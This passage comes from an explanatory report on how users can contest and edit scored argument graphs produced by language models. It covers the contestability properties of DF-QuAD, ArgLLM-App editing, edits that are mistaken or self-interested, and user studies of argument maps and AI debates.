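| Add a second supporter rated 0.7 | 0.505 |
| Give the attack an edge weight of one half | 0.625 |
| Relabel the attack as a support | 0.985 |
| Raise the root base score to 0.7 | 0.56 |

Each of these changes reverses the verdict, but they express different objections. A person who lowers the attacker's score is objecting that the argument is poor. Adding a reply to the attacker makes the same objection but also gives a reason, which other people can examine. A person who lowers the edge weight accepts that the argument may be true but thinks it matters less to this claim. Relabelling the attack corrects a misreading, which is most useful when a system has extracted its links from documents. Raising the root's base score reverses the verdict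 without giving a reason.

A medical scenario in *GroundWork* shows why it helps to separate an argument from its link to a claim. A researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the tool finds sixteen pieces of evidence for it and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and a trial of one such drug in patients had failed. The researcher accepts the mouse results but disputes the step from mice to patients, which none of the sources states. In a graph with edge weights, she would lower the weights of those links and keep the arguments' base scores unchanged.

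A user can raise all these objections with a chatbot too, in ordinary words. Unlike a fixed rule, the chatbot can also explain why an objection fails. If the user shows that a source is a forgery, the chatbot may reconsider everything that depends on it, whereas in a graph the user has to find and edit each affected argument. But nothing guarantees that the chatbot will act on a sound objection.

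### The two contestability properties

Freedman and colleagues prove that certain edits to an ArgLLM tree can never backfire. Let τ(x) be an argument's base score, σ(x) its final strength and α the root, and let τ′ and σ′ be the values after an edit. As before, an argument β favours the claim if its path to the root contains an even number of attacks, and counts against it if the number is odd. The two properties are:

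- Base score contestability: if τ′(β) > τ(β) and nothing else changes, then σ′(α) ≥ σ(α) when β favours the claim, and σ′(α) ≤ σ(α) when β counts against it.
- Argument relation contestability: if the edit adds a new argument β with a link to one existing argument, the same two inequalities hold.

Strengthening or adding an argument never helps the opposing side. By the same reasoning, lowering an argument's score or removing it never hurts that side.

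DF-QuAD has both properties for the following reasons:

1. Raising an argument's base score never lowers its own final strength.
2. A stronger supporter can only increase the combined support S, so the argument it supports never gets weaker. A stronger attacker can only increase the combined attack A, so its target never gets stronger.
3. The change passes up the path to the root one argument at a time. Each attack on the way reverses its direction, and an even number of reversals restores the original direction.
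4. A new argument with no replies acts like one that was already in the tree with a base score of 0. Adding it therefore amounts to raising a base score.

Counting attacks by hand is easy to get wrong. In one of their examples, Freedman and colleagues count a single attack between an argument and the root but classify the argument as favouring the claim, which contradicts their definition. A system should therefore show users which side each argument is on.

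The proof also requires that each argument has only one path to the root claim. Suppose two arguments support a neutral root claim, but the first also attacks the second because they disagree about a detail. The second has a base score of 0.9. If a user raises the first argument's base score from 0.2 to 0.5, the claim's strength falls from 0.89 to 0.86, because weakening the second argument outweighs the first's added support. Graphs built from documents, such as ArgRAG's, can contain this pattern, so editing them may have the opposite of the effect the user intended.

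### Edits that change too little

Both properties allow equality, so an edit in the right direction may leave the claim's strength unchanged. Suppose the model also wrote that milk thickens phlegm and gave this second attacker a score of 1. DF-QuAD's combined attack is then at its maximum of 1, whatever the first attacker's score. The claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.35, and it stays there if the user lowers the first attacker from 0.9 to 0.5. Removing only the second attacker raises the strength to 0.40, which doesn't reverse the verdict. The user has to weaken both, for example by lowering the first to 0.5 and the second to below 0.4.

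Freedman and colleagues also define a stricter version of each property, in which the edit must always move the root, and report that quadratic energy satisfies it. With both attackers present, lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the claim from 0.20 to 0.30 under quadratic energy. They make an exception for a root whose strength is already 1, but the stricter version needs others, such as when an attacker has a base score of 0 and no supporters. Its strength stays at 0, so a reply to it has no effect.

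Even a guaranteed change in a claim's score can be too small to matter. If the second attacker had a score of 0.99 instead of 1, the edit would also raise the claim's score under DF-QuAD, but only from 0.3505 to 0.3525.

Giving the root claim its own base score can also prevent a good correction from changing the verdict. In the original tree with one attacker, if the model doubted the claim and gave it a base score of 0.3, lowering the attacker's score to 0.5 would raise the claim's final score from 0.24 to 0.44 without changing the verdict. The user would then have to dispute the claim's base score too.

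Neither property applies once a language model rewrites the graph. Vasileiou and colleagues envisage systems that regenerate the graph to satisfy the reasons and constraints people state. The new graph may contain different arguments and scores, which could move the verdict in either direction.

### Working back from a desired result

Sometimes a user thinks a result is wrong but doesn't know which part of the graph to change. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, present an algorithm for this situation. The user chooses an argument and the strength it should have, and the algorithm looks for edge weights that produce that strength, leaving the base scores as they are:

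1. Increase each edge weight in turn by a tiny amount, and measure how much the chosen argument's strength changes.
2. Adjust all the weights in proportion to these effects, in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target. Keep every weight between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target, or stop after 1,000 rounds and try again from other starting weights.

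In the milk example with one attacker, suppose the user wants the claim to have a strength of 0.60. The support already has the maximum weight of 1, so the algorithm can only reduce the weight of the attack, which it lowers to about 0.56. To accept the claim at 0.60, the user would have to treat the lack of studies as little more than half as relevant as it is in the original graph.

In this tree, a target strength for the claim must lie between 0.05 and 0.85. The claim is weakest when the attack has full weight and the support has none, and strongest in the opposite case. Yin and colleagues prove that, in a graph without cycles, some set of weights produces any strength between the two extremes.

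Their main example seems to fail this test. A film scores 0.827, but the user thinks it should score 0.3. The published strengths imply that no set of weights can bring the score below about 0.78, because most of it comes from the film's own base score and the only direct attacker is very weak. The user would have to change the base score instead.

The algorithm always reached its target in tests on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, usually in a fraction of a second. The researchers set each target halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so a solution always existed. The algorithm also succeeded on denser graphs with up to 904 links.

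These tests measured whether the algorithm could find weights that produce a target number, not whether those weights were reasonable. Usually many sets of weights would produce it, and the algorithm doesn't look for the most plausible one. Choosing weights to fit a conclusion also resembles the rationalisation that argument graphs are supposed to prevent. It is therefore safer to use the algorithm to learn what a different verdict would require than to obtain that verdict.

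### Editing in ArgLLM-App

Dejl and colleagues built ArgLLM-App, the public web version of ArgLLM, so that people can edit the tree directly. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. In their example, the claim is that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. The app has written two layers of arguments, and the user is about to add a supporter in a third. The two-layer limit therefore applies to what the model writes, and users can add deeper layers where they disagree.

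Users can also type information into the chat, and the app turns it into arguments that attack or support the relevant ones. This is easier than editing a graph, but as in an ordinary conversation with a language model, the user can't be sure how the model will interpret an objection. The user can check the graph to see whether the model put the objection in the right place.

The sliders can mislead users who want to reject an argument outright. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0 can still gain strength from its supporters. For example, if it has a supporter with strength 0.8 and an attacker with strength 0.3, its final strength is 0.5. A "delete" button that also removed everything below the argument would avoid this problem.

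The app handles one yes-or-no decision and one user at a time. Dejl and colleagues suggest letting several people work on the same tree. This would suit decisions that affect more than one person, but it would require a way to settle conflicting edits.

### Mistaken and self-interested edits

The contestability properties apply equally to good and bad edits. If a doctor lowers the score of the objection about milk to 0.5 after careful thought, the claim's strength becomes 0.60. A milk seller who makes the same edit because he wants the answer to be "true" gets the same result. A chatbot might reject the seller's challenge, but it might also reject the doctor's. When many decisions share a graph, as in ArgEval, a bad edit can also affect later cases.

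ArgLLM-App users can also get a verdict they prefer by changing the semantics, since the app lets them choose among DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics. As shown earlier, these can give opposite verdicts on the same tree. Switching semantics until the verdict changes does not identify a flaw in the arguments, so an organisation that uses such a system for real decisions should fix the semantics beforehand.

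Defenders can reply that a bad edit to a graph is easier to detect than a bad influence on a conversation. It changes a specific number, argument or link, so another person can find, dispute and reverse it. This works only if the system keeps the original graph and records who changed what. *GroundWork* keeps the graph it extracts from documents unchanged and puts edits in a separate working graph, which marks each item as extracted or added later. The language model can propose changes to the working graph, but a person must accept them before they take effect. People's own edits need no approval, so the design guards better against the model's mistakes than against a user's.

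Vasileiou and colleagues argue that such systems need defined roles and rules for resolving disagreements. For a decision about a loan or a benefit, for instance, applicants could add any argument they liked, but someone with no stake in the outcome would set the score that determines how much it counts. The outcome would then depend on that person's judgement, as it does in an ordinary appeal.

### Unclear numbers and large graphs

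Even a careful and honest user may not know what a score of 0.7 means, because ArgLLM's scores combine relevance and truth. People who agree about an argument may still choose different numbers for it. If one user rates the objection about milk at 0.65 and another at 0.75, the claim ends at 0.525 for the first and 0.475 for the second, so they get opposite verdicts.

In a tree with a neutral root and one argument on each side, an interface could let the user choose the stronger argument instead of giving an exact number. For larger trees, it could show the value at which changing an argument's score would change the verdict, so the user only has to decide whether the argument deserves more or less than that. Neither approach helps much when several scores are doubtful at once.

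Large graphs are also hard to read. Freedman and colleagues reply that a system can pick out the arguments that matter most, so people need to check only those. Researchers have developed several ways to do this. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) analyses methods for measuring how much one argument contributes to another's strength. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* looks for changes that are sufficient or necessary to explain why a result differs. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) examines when such an explanation can be found.

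A single edit can make a short list of important arguments out of date. In the milk example with two attackers, the first one, at 0.9, has no influence as long as the second is at 1. A system that measures each argument's influence by deleting it would therefore direct the user only to the second. If the user lowers the second to 0.2, the claim rises only to 0.39, and the first attacker becomes the main obstacle. The system should update the list after every edit, and users shouldn't assume that an argument missing from the list is sound.

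### What researchers have tested with people

The largest relevant user study tested whether people could find errors in argument graphs, but not whether they could correct a decision by editing one. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a language model's reasoning either as an argument map or as organised text with the same content. Each participant answered 15 logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles, saw the model's reasoning for each and could then change their answer. The model's reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the 15 puzzles.

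On the logic puzzles, people who saw maps followed the model's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than people who read text, and replaced them with the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the visual puzzles, people who saw maps corrected the model 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues think this is because abstract maps are poorly suited to visual patterns.

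People's opinions of the maps did not match their results. On the logic puzzles, the maps improved results, but people found them less satisfying and more demanding than text. On the visual puzzles, the maps made results worse, but people found them more satisfying and helpful than text. Surveying users about whether they like an argument graph therefore can't show whether it helps them catch mistakes.

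Some of the ten people who tried an early version of the maps before the main study found the larger ones overwhelming. One suggested three or four layers with three to five items each, or at most about 20 items in total, but a full ArgLLM-App tree can have 73.

*GroundWork* reports hour-long guided walkthroughs with four experts. They liked being able to judge an argument piece by piece, but each weighed evidence differently. The lawyer said a Supreme Court ruling outweighs lower courts' decisions, the immunologist gave less weight to papers without peer review, and the consultant considered how recent the information was. A single base score would hide these differences. The walkthroughs did not measure whether the tool improved anyone's conclusions.

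Some experiments with people predate this use of language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes one in which participants read two sides of a discussion and chose which of four arguments they would use next. The researchers compared these choices with the arguments accepted under grounded and other semantics. Such experiments test whether formal rules match human reasoning, not whether people can correct a machine's graph.

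No published study seems to have given outside users a scored graph written by a language model, let them edit it and measured whether the verdicts became more accurate. Freedman and colleagues only planned human evaluations of ArgLLM, and the ArgLLM-App paper reports none. Yin and colleagues list them as future work, as does the *ARGORA* paper. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* describes successful corrections in ArgEval, but the system's own designers made them.

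Such a study could plant errors in some graphs and leave others correct. Researchers would then count how many wrong verdicts people corrected and how many right ones they changed to wrong, and compare both counts with those for people who objected in a chat. Vasileiou and colleagues would also measure mental effort and whether people and AI together decide better than either alone.

### People judging AI debates

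A study led by researchers at the University of Buenos Aires gives indirect evidence that arguments from both sides help people correct themselves (Carro, Mester et al., 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in ordinary text, with three short turns each, and the participants chose again.

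Among people who read both sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. These percentages fit 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Reading both sides therefore seems to have helped, while one-sided advice did not.

The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with so few people, its final accuracy was not clearly above that level. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports that the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without outside experts to check them.

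Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the answers of small groups and giving confident members more weight. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. For argument graphs, this suggests collecting several people's scores separately before anyone sees the others' edits, though nobody in this study saw a graph, a score or a formal verdict.

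The debates did not reliably help language models acting as judges. When the researchers gave them no beliefs about the topic beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a designer who replaces the human user with a second model to review and edit the graph can't assume that the verdicts will improve.
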